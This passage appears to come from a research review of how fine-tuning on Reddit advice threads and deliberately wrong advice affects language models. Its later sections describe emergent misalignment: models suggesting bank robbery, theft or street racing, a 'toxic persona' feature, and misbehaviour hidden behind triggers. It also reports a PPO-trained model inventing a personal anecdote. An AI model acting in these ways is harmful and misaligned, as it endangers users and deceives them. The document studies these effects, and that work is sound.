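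GPT-5.2 still relied on round numbers and fixed rules. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and let portfolio allocations drift as markets moved. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results. The test compares advice with a theory in a simulation, so it doesn't show how real customers would fare.

Training on preference pairs can also teach a model style when the developer wants it to learn facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that in one of its synthetic preference sets, the rejected answer was factually wrong in only about a third of pairs, and the rest differed only in style. In its tests of updating a model's knowledge, accuracy fell sharply late in training when the model was trained on all the pairs at a commonly used learning rate. SocialFinanceQA doesn't label factual errors, so a developer can't tell how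 many of its pairs would teach a model financial facts.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, still lists SocialFinanceQA as a useful resource because its questions reflect how people talk about money. Some later projects have found other sources for the answers. *Fin-Ally* (2025) used model-written responses validated by two financial experts, and *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which describes the personal-finance model Kuvera, included accuracy among its ranking criteria. Bad answers can also affect a model's behaviour beyond financial questions. Researchers use risky financial advice to induce wider misbehaviour in models, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

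### How good are the stock tips?

Financial advice is easier to study than medical or legal advice because a stock recommendation has a measurable result. Several researchers have tested r/wallstreetbets this way and reached different conclusions.

Buz and de Melo, who also worked on SocialFinanceQA, give the most favourable account in *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023). They extracted recommendations about S&P 500 companies from more than 1.6 million forum posts and compared them with over 16,000 from investment banks. The forum's recommendations had average returns competitive with those of the best banks, although some lost money. The forum was also better than almost all the banks at spotting the top-performing stocks.

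*Place Your Bets?* studied the forum's "due diligence" reports, posts in which users research a company and make a case for trading its shares. These reports predicted returns until the GameStop episode of early 2021, when a surge of buying forced traders who had bet against the company to buy its shares back at rising prices. Afterwards, many more reports promoted stocks that were attracting attention or seemed open to another squeeze. Earlier research on more than 2,000 posts from 2018 to 2020, described in *Money*, found that stocks with "buy" recommendations gained an average of 1.1% within two days.

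Other studies found little skill among posters. Wildi concludes in *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?* that the forum gives little or no signal about future prices except for "meme" stocks such as GameStop. According to Alpha Architect (2023), Chacon, Morillon and Wang examined 40 of the most active posters and found that their picks beat a standard benchmark by an average of 0.25% over two days, with a median slightly below zero. Individual posters' averages ranged from a loss of almost 15% to a gain of almost 15%. On StockTwits, a separate social network for traders, a study covered by Sherwood News classed 28% of more than 29,000 influencers as skilled and found that most did worse than the market.

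Differences in period and in the choice of stocks probably explain some of the disagreement. *Place Your Bets?* found that the same kind of post from the same forum was informative in 2019 but not in 2022. This is a problem for anyone using an archive, because a model trained on posts from both years without dates can't tell which are which.

These studies show little about SocialFinanceQA as a whole, since r/wallstreetbets supplies only 3% of it. Far more of the dataset is advice on matters such as paying off a car loan or saving for retirement, which the studies don't evaluate and which can't be checked against a share price. Even a stock tip that gains 1.1% in two days may be terrible advice for someone who needs the money for rent.

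### What a regulated adviser has to find out

In the US, brokers have to consider the customer as well as the investment. FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a rule from the body that oversees brokers, requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the particular customer. The broker must make a reasonable effort to learn nine things:

- age
- other investments
- financial situation and needs
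- tax status
- investment objectives
- investment experience
- time horizon, meaning how long the customer plans to invest
- liquidity needs, meaning how readily the customer must be able to turn the investment into cash
- risk tolerance, which covers both ability and willingness to lose money

FINRA notes that this rule does not apply to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The list is still useful for seeing what a thread leaves out. The person asking about the S&P 500 fund gave none of the nine pieces of information on it.

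According to FINRA's guidance, a broker may not make assumptions about facts that a customer declines to give, but may still make a recommendation if the known facts are enough to support it. The broker usually only has to ask the customer to meet the rule's requirement to seek missing facts. Under the SocialFinanceQA criteria, an answer that asks about age and debts could lose marks for going beyond the scope of the post.

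The preferred Reddit reply to that post suggested a mix of four funds. Its writer admitted that one was a slightly aggressive choice and just a personal preference, so the advice reflected the writer's own risk tolerance. Someone reading the thread can see this and discount the advice, but SFT trains a model to suggest the same mix to an asker whose circumstances are unknown.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings of AI advice change when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They used posts from finance and health subreddits to create questions that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and little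 support, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. Adding up to five personal facts to the question did not fully close the gap. The team did not formally check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Models can also be given a client's full profile and use very little of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investments. For most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of what predicted the recommendation, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the profile facts more evenly.

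Relying on one answer is risky because people don't answer consistently. In a US survey used in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), 41% of households gave a different answer about risk two years later. The researchers changed only the risk answer in the profiles of 800 of the surveyed households and asked seven current models how much each household should put into stocks. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by about 4 points at most.

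Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from test theory to estimate how far advice ought to move. If *m* is the risk attitude that a client's other facts predict and *x* is the stated answer, the best estimate of the true attitude is

*m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers (0.47 in the survey) and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain (0.21), so λ is about 0.33. If a client's age and finances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. Discounting the answers this way would cut the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The calculation treats changes between the two surveys as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between them, and some people may really have become more cautious.

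Telling the models that risk answers are unreliable also led them to recommend 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to clients who were unwilling to take any risk. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, one question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the earlier answer, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed that the new answer was right.

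## What models pick up from ordinary forum text

After training on finance threads, one version of Llama-2 wrote, incorrectly, that an S&P 500 fund holds some bonds. The SocialFinanceQA experiment can't show whether the model picked up that mistake from Reddit or whether the training degraded what it had learned earlier. A developer needs to know which, because deleting false replies from the data would fix only the first problem.

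### What imitation predicts

Suppose a forum has many replies to the same question, and a model learns their proportions exactly. If 60% of the replies are right and the model picks its answers at random in those proportions, it is right 60% of the time.

Developers can use a setting called temperature, written τ, to change how strongly a model favours its likelier answers. An answer with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

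Suppose that on each of two questions, 40% of the forum's replies are right. On the first, the other replies are split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% each. On the second, the other 60% all give the same wrong answer.

| Temperature | Chance of a right answer, scattered mistakes | Chance of a right answer, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

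The forum is equally unreliable on both questions. At a low temperature, the model answers the first far more accurately than the forum does, but it does far worse on the second because it repeats the misconception every time.

Condorcet's jury theorem describes the same effect in a vote. For nine independent people who each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, the chance that at least five are right is

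Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73.

If nine people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If all nine learned the answer from the same source, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time and the other eight answers add no information.

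Real forums probably fall between these cases, since later commenters can read earlier replies. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a group's answers are equivalent to: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for ten language models acting as judges. It averaged 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, as the formula predicts. Nine forum users with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 3.4 independent users. A majority of three independent people is right only 65% of the time. The correlation on an advice forum is unknown and probably varies by topic.

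A developer who asks several strong models to check a forum's replies may still miss the mistakes its members share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more errors in common. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among their most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

### Chess games and false arithmetic

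A model can outperform everyone it imitates, provided their mistakes differ. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a setting where each source is equally likely to answer any question. They proved that a model sampling in proportion to its data can't beat the best of its sources there, because its average performance is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature acts as a majority vote and can make the model outperform every source.

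To test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from, researchers trained small models on online chess games between players below a set rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Those players' moves varied less in common positions, which the researchers think left fewer individual blunders to average out.

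The improvement in chess came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It may help with advice in the same way if most replies are adequate and a few contain an unusual, serious mistake. The chess result is less reassuring for mistakes that many posters share, such as a legal myth that half the forum believes.

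Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared mistakes. The experiment trained models only on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

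A model that only copied frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce, combined. The largest model in the main experiment assigned the correct solution 59% when trained with random errors and 49% when trained with a consistent false rule. When the models wrote out their most likely answers to test problems, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time and those trained with the false rule 35.5%. Krestnikov notes that random errors divide the wrong-answer probability among many alternatives, so the correct answer can be the most likely one without gaining any probability. The table of temperatures shows the same effect.

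When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and this rose to 90% of comparisons when the rule supplied 80% of the solutions. Krestnikov also consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text showed no preference for the true version.

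The main models had at most 86 million parameters, and the smaller ones showed no clear preference for correct solutions even against random errors. Models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design. A commercial model's training data also includes statutes and textbooks that contradict a forum's myths, so the majority view on the forum isn't the only influence on what the model learns. Fine-tuning on forum replies at the end of training could still give those replies more influence than their share of the training text would suggest.

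### Ethical and unethical tips in AdvisorQA

A model can pick up a forum's standards of behaviour as well as its factual mistakes. In *AdvisorQA*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a training set from 8,000 threads on r/LifeProTips, a forum for everyday advice, and 1,350 on r/UnethicalLifeProTips, whose rules permit only unethical tips. They included the second group, about 14% of the threads, to give researchers a safety problem to work on.

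To measure helpfulness, the team trained a model to predict how voters had ranked the replies. The training used the Plackett-Luce method, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It multiplies the probability that the top reply beats all the others by the probability that the second beats those below it, and so on down the list. The model picked the top reply over the runner-up 57.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for human raters. The helpfulness measure is therefore a fairly rough estimate of how likely a reply is to win votes on these forums.

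For harmlessness, they used LifeTox, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe advice. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the threads and trained them further with either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness model served as the reward model for PPO.

SFT made both models more helpful but less harmless. PPO strengthened both effects, while DPO recovered most of the lost harmlessness. The team also varied the share of unethical advice for Llama, which scored 0.78 for harmlessness before training (higher is safer).

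| Unethical share of training data | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Training on Reddit advice with no unethical threads made the model safer by this measure. Kim and colleagues report that this model was about as helpful as the one trained on the mixture. The drop to 0.66 therefore came from the unethical threads they had added, which were a modest share of the mixture.

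PPO and DPO produced different results because they train a model toward different things. The helpfulness model learned from votes on both forums, and on r/UnethicalLifeProTips people vote for clever unethical advice. PPO trains toward whatever scores well, including such advice. DPO stays closer to the example replies, most of which were safe. If a forum had a larger share of bad advice, DPO could make the model less safe.

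The harmlessness scores are less convincing because LifeTox's developers trained it on labels from the same two forums. A model that learns to write like a typical r/LifeProTips user could score better even if its advice is no safer. The evaluation also omits correctness. When Kim and colleagues studied what their helpfulness model favoured, they considered seven qualities, including empathy, creativity and ethics, but not accuracy. Their model favoured empathy, creativity and practical advice, while GPT-4 gave more weight to ethics and clarity.

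One published example shows a model writing like a forum user. When asked how to spend less time looking at a phone, the PPO-trained Llama suggested meeting new people and added, "I went a full year not using social media." The DPO version gave a numbered list of tips without a personal story. The PPO model invented its experience, but anecdotes do well with Reddit voters, as the Stanford preference data also suggested. A single example can't show how often PPO produces invented experiences, but it suggests that developers should check for them, especially in medical advice, where "this worked for me" could persuade someone to try a treatment.

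### Reddit as a control in the Moltbook Files

Kim and colleagues chose forums with known rules. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used a general Reddit sample in *The Moltbook Files*, but only as a comparison for their main subject, Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where AI agents write the posts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, then repeated the training with the same number of Reddit samples. They used light, medium and heavy training settings for each dataset, ranging from one pass through the data to three, with more adjustable parameters at each step.

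Brach and colleagues tested the models on a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* (2021), with one true option per question. *TruthfulQA* has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. According to *HalluLens* (2025), its subjects include health, law and finance. The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions when it wrote its own answers, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful, which fits the idea that they were better at imitating common misconceptions.

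Each model was also asked questions designed to detect emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. Another model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored ten responses to each question out of 100 for alignment and coherence.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 99.4 ± 1.2 |
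| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 92.5 ± 4.1 | 98.8 ± 1.6 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 ± 16.8 | 89.4 ± 21.5 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 90.0 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 96.9 ± 2.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 88.8 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 94.4 ± 4.3 |

The fall from 36.6% to about 21% is not strong evidence that Reddit makes models less truthful, because the Reddit-trained models did no better or worse than chance. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the language model Gopher, gives the expected score from guessing as 22.6%. With 817 questions, luck alone could move a guesser's score by about 3 points in either direction.

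That pattern doesn't fit well with a model that has learned Reddit's misconceptions. Such a model should choose the tempting false options and score clearly below random guessing. Only the heavily trained Moltbook model scored below guessing, and only slightly. The Reddit score also reached its lowest point after the lightest training, and two more passes through the data didn't lower it further. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because a mixture of learned errors and retained knowledge could produce the same score.

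Brach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on social media reduces truthfulness in general. They did not test neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles or equipment manuals, so the cause could be the fine-tuning itself. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a comparable side effect, in which fine-tuning on specific tasks, without any harmful examples, raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen 7B. The tasks included writing database queries, which contain no forum opinions. This result concerns harmful answers, so a similar test of truthfulness would be needed to explain the Moltbook scores.

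The scoring method makes a third explanation possible, a change in style. In the multiple-choice test, a model's answer is the option to whose wording it assigns the highest probability after the question. Training on blunt, informal posts could make a carefully worded option less probable, even if the model would still give the right answer in its own words.

Style matters a great deal on TruthfulQA. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025), showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version with one true and one false option, similar in length and format where possible, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. *Judging by the Cover* describes a basic statistical model that can still distinguish the new version's true answers from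 its false ones using six surface features, including length, negations and the amount of hedging. Brach and colleagues used the older version.

The alignment scores are harder to interpret than the truthfulness scores. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the heavily trained Moltbook model scored almost the same as the original. The lowest Reddit score, 75.0, has a range of about 58 to 92, which overlaps with the original model's. The heavy Reddit setting gives clearer evidence of a drop of about 6 points. These ranges reflect variation between answers, not how much the scores would change if the team repeated the training.

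The Reddit sample was not a collection of advice threads, so the experiment is weak evidence about r/AskDocs or r/legaladvice. A better design would compare different kinds of text from one platform. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) does this with posts from Twitter/X. In one comparison, one model trains on "junk" posts, which are short and very popular, and another trains on control posts. For advice, researchers could train one model on high-scoring replies that experts judged wrong and another on high-scoring replies they judged right. A third model, trained on neutral text of the same length, would show how much damage fine-tuning does by itself.

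### Does forum training change how sure a model sounds?

No published experiment appears to measure a model's hedging and calibration before and after fine-tuning on advice threads. Calibration is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. For example, if a model's answers are right 70% of the time when hedged with "probably" and 95% of the time without a hedge, its wording gives people useful guidance.

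In the deposit example, a model sounded too sure because its training data left out the state. A model can also sound too sure when no facts are missing. Suppose doctors tell 100 people, without hedging, that their test results are normal, and are right about 95 of them. A model trained on these replies learns to write the same flat sentence, but if it is right only 70% of the time, it makes six times as many mistakes while sounding just as sure. Stock phrases such as "I'm not a doctor", which appeared in the answers of models trained on MedRedQA, can make a model sound unsure even when it is right, and a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help a reader identify the wrong ones.

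Fine-tuning can also change how a model hedges. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) measured how confident a model was in its own answers, added matching expressions of doubt, and trained the model on the result. Its hedges became well calibrated, particularly in answers that made a single claim. Hedges in forum replies reflect the writer's confidence, not the model's. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, and that explicit prompting or fine-tuning can help. Neither study used forum threads.

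Models may learn overconfidence more from human preference labels than from ordinary web text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 and Llama-2 models at different stages of training to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate how certain they were. The base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and so did a GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning from human preferences, the pattern reversed. These are old models answering exam questions, so the result may not carry over to a current assistant giving legal advice.

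Zhou and colleagues found that those labels were biased against doubt. They examined several preference datasets, including one from Anthropic, and found doubt expressed in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seemed to dislike hedging but not to prefer strong certainty. An open reward model trained on these datasets gave much larger differences. When the team used it to score only the opening words of answers about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, openings such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged openings averaged −1.86.

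Readers also treat a plain statement as a confident one. In one of the team's experiments, 25 people saw the start of an AI system's answer to a difficult geography question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit claims of certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. A model that learns to drop "I think" from legal advice could therefore discourage people from checking a deadline, even if it never claims to be certain.

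Newer reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including some of the highest-ranked. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to knowledge and maths questions. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to prefer the one without the hedge. Confident writers may get more Reddit votes because they know more, but that can't explain this result, because the researchers changed only the wording.

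Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without retraining the models. They averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, then removed the component that separated the two averages. The adjusted models scored direct answers higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The five models were general-purpose, so it is unclear whether the adjustment would work on a reward model trained on Reddit votes.

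## Models trained on deliberately wrong advice

The forum text in the previous section contained whatever mistakes its writers happened to make. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on deliberately wrong advice written by a language model, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. After training on bad car maintenance tips, for example, one model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

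Brach and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark for it, defines it as a shift toward misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the field of the training data. The definition excludes a model that learns from bad medical advice and then gives more of it, as well as a model that gives harmful answers only because training damaged its abilities. Ordinary bad medical advice is still the more immediate danger for someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

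### The OpenAI study

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. That June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o invent 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o then answered each question three times, once correctly, once with obvious errors and once with subtle ones.

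| Version | Advice to someone who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna |
|---|---|
| Correct | Drink water, use a saline nasal spray and see a health professional, because the nosebleeds keep happening |
| Obviously wrong | Spend more time in the sauna so your body gets used to it |
| Subtly wrong | Take a low-dose aspirin before each visit to stop blood vessels from bursting |

Aspirin makes bleeding harder to stop, but the subtly wrong version sounds like something a confident forum user might write. Both wrong versions also discourage seeing a doctor.

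The team fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on each set of answers and asked the resulting models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another GPT-4o model graded the answers for malice, including encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The team excluded incoherent and absurd answers, and checked the grader by reading a sample of the answers it scored worst.

Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, and no set of correct advice did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The team excluded absurd replies when grading, which may explain part of that difference, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

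About 10 of the 44 test questions concerned health, so some of the harm measured in the health-trained model was in the subject it was trained on. That can't explain the whole effect, since training on wrong answers about maths and cars had similar results.

Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment without example answers, by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccuracy. The health version failed because the model never learned to earn a high reward. A reward model trained on forum votes can also favour wrong answers. However, OpenAI's grader was designed to reward inaccuracy and did so consistently, whereas forum voters often choose the better reply.

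### How much wrong data does it take?

A developer is unlikely to train on a dataset in which every answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 answers. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. They did not report mixtures for law or finance.

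*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested both of those fields, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. It reports how often the trained models gave malicious answers to questions outside their training field.

| Type of wrong answer | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Finance, subtle | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
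| Law, subtle | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |

Subtle errors were worse only when nearly all the data was wrong. Models trained on insecure code gave no malicious answers at any proportion. The paper's health table repeats the finance figures exactly, so it gives no separate estimate for health. The discussion section includes a warning about a steep rise in misaligned outputs with only 10% to 25% wrong data, but the paper's tables show no broad misalignment at those levels.

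Dangerous advice within the field appeared at a lower share of wrong training data than general malice did. When a quarter of the training data consisted of obviously wrong legal answers, 1% of the model's answers to legal questions were dangerous. This rose to 6% when half the data was wrong and 37% when three quarters was wrong. In finance, the corresponding figures were 0%, 10% and 51%. A legal assistant could therefore start giving dangerous legal advice while still passing a test for general malice.

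The results for subtle errors are harder to trust when the model is tested in the same field it was trained on. When half the legal training answers were subtly wrong, the judge rated none of the model's 100 legal answers poor or dangerous. The correct half of the data may have kept the model accurate, but the judge was a language model and may have missed subtle errors.

### What good data repairs and what it hides

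Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of good data could reverse the effect. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to the original training, lowered it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after longer retraining.

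Later work makes this repair look less complete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

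Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had the same result. At 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions but 22.3% when an instruction asked for answers formatted like code. Adding good data after the bad data worked better. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the code format was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

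Results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a developer's tests could miss misbehaviour in a forum-trained model, although none of their experiments used forum data. The model might misbehave only when a user's message resembles a Reddit post, with a long personal story and a question at the end. Standard test questions are short and would probably not trigger the misbehaviour.

### The persona explanation

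Wang and colleagues use personas, the characters a model learns to imitate, to explain why training on bad advice can lead to malice. Pretraining text includes writing by trolls and criminals, so a model learns to write like them too. Fine-tuning on wrong advice favours any change that makes the wrong answers more probable. The model could learn the errors one topic at a time, but strengthening a character who gives bad advice about everything lowers the loss on all the examples at once. That character also does other harmful things, such as recommending crime, which the model then does when a user asks about something else.

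To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features of Reddit replies. It split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. The team selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misalignment.

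Ten features had the strongest effect. The team named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

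Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original model, with no other change, lowered its loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. A malicious character therefore helps the model predict wrong advice, which supports the link to training. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, too little for the behavioural tests to detect a problem. The team says it still has a limited understanding of how these features produce particular behaviours.

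A simple calculation shows why the share of wrong answers might matter so much. Suppose that one person wrote the whole training set, either a sincere adviser who is wrong 20% of the time or a saboteur who is wrong 95% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the writer is the saboteur by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Each right answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.80 = 1/16. One right answer therefore cancels out

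ln 16 / ln 4.75 ≈ 1.8

wrong ones, and the saboteur becomes the better explanation only if more than 64% of the answers are wrong. If a sincere adviser would be wrong only 5% of the time, the tipping point falls to 50%.

The error rates are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally compare two writers. A forum also has thousands of writers, so a model could learn that some are unreliable without adopting one character for every answer. The calculation still shows that the error rate matters only in comparison with that of an honest adviser on the same subject.

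### Bad medical and risky financial advice in smaller models

Turner and colleagues released three more datasets in 2025, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, so incoherence does not explain the misaligned answers.

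*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on bad medical advice, the model suggested stealing from someone to gain leverage. After training on risky financial advice, it recommended street racing for a thrill. In the paper, an answer counts as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the training field. This matters for the financial data because one of the standard test questions is about making "a quick buck", and a reckless answer could simply be more bad financial advice.

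Mixing in ordinary conversations greatly weakened the effect in a December 2025 experiment. For *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) needed misaligned models to test a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT separately on each of the three datasets, with general chat data making up half of each training set. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time (±8 percentage points). The other five showed negligible misalignment.

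This is encouraging for developers who mix advice threads with other training data. However, the team asked only ten standard questions, and Dubiński and colleagues later showed that such questions can fail to reveal misalignment in models trained on mixed data.

Low rates of misalignment also need to be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Using the eight questions other researchers use, it found misalignment in 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers. A 5% rate in a forum-trained model might therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning, unrelated to wrong advice. The much higher rates in the main experiments are harder to explain this way, especially since correct advice caused no misalignment in OpenAI's tests.

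### Finding the examples that do the damage

If a few examples caused most of the harm, a developer could remove them and keep the rest. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models. The researchers mainly trained OLMo 3 7B, using deliberately wrong advice from OpenAI about cars, careers and education.

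The team estimated each training example's influence, meaning how much the model's behaviour would change if that example counted slightly more in training. The standard formula for example *z* is

influence(*z*) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, *z*),

where θ is the model's parameters, φ measures how misaligned its answers are, and ℓ is its loss on the example. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for the fact that some parameters are easier to move than others. An example has a high score if learning it pushes the parameters toward more misaligned answers.

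The exact calculation is too expensive for a language model, so the team used approximations. They checked the scores by removing examples and retraining the model 12 times for each test. These are the results for career advice:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 wrong answers | About 45% |
| A random fifth removed | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth removed | About 40% |
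| The least influential fifth removed | Almost 55% |
| A random 5% of the answers only | Slightly more than with all of them |

Removing the worst fifth of the data helped very little because the remaining examples were more than enough to misalign the model. A random 5% of the data is only about 295 answers. Even the least influential examples misaligned the model when the team trained on enough of them.

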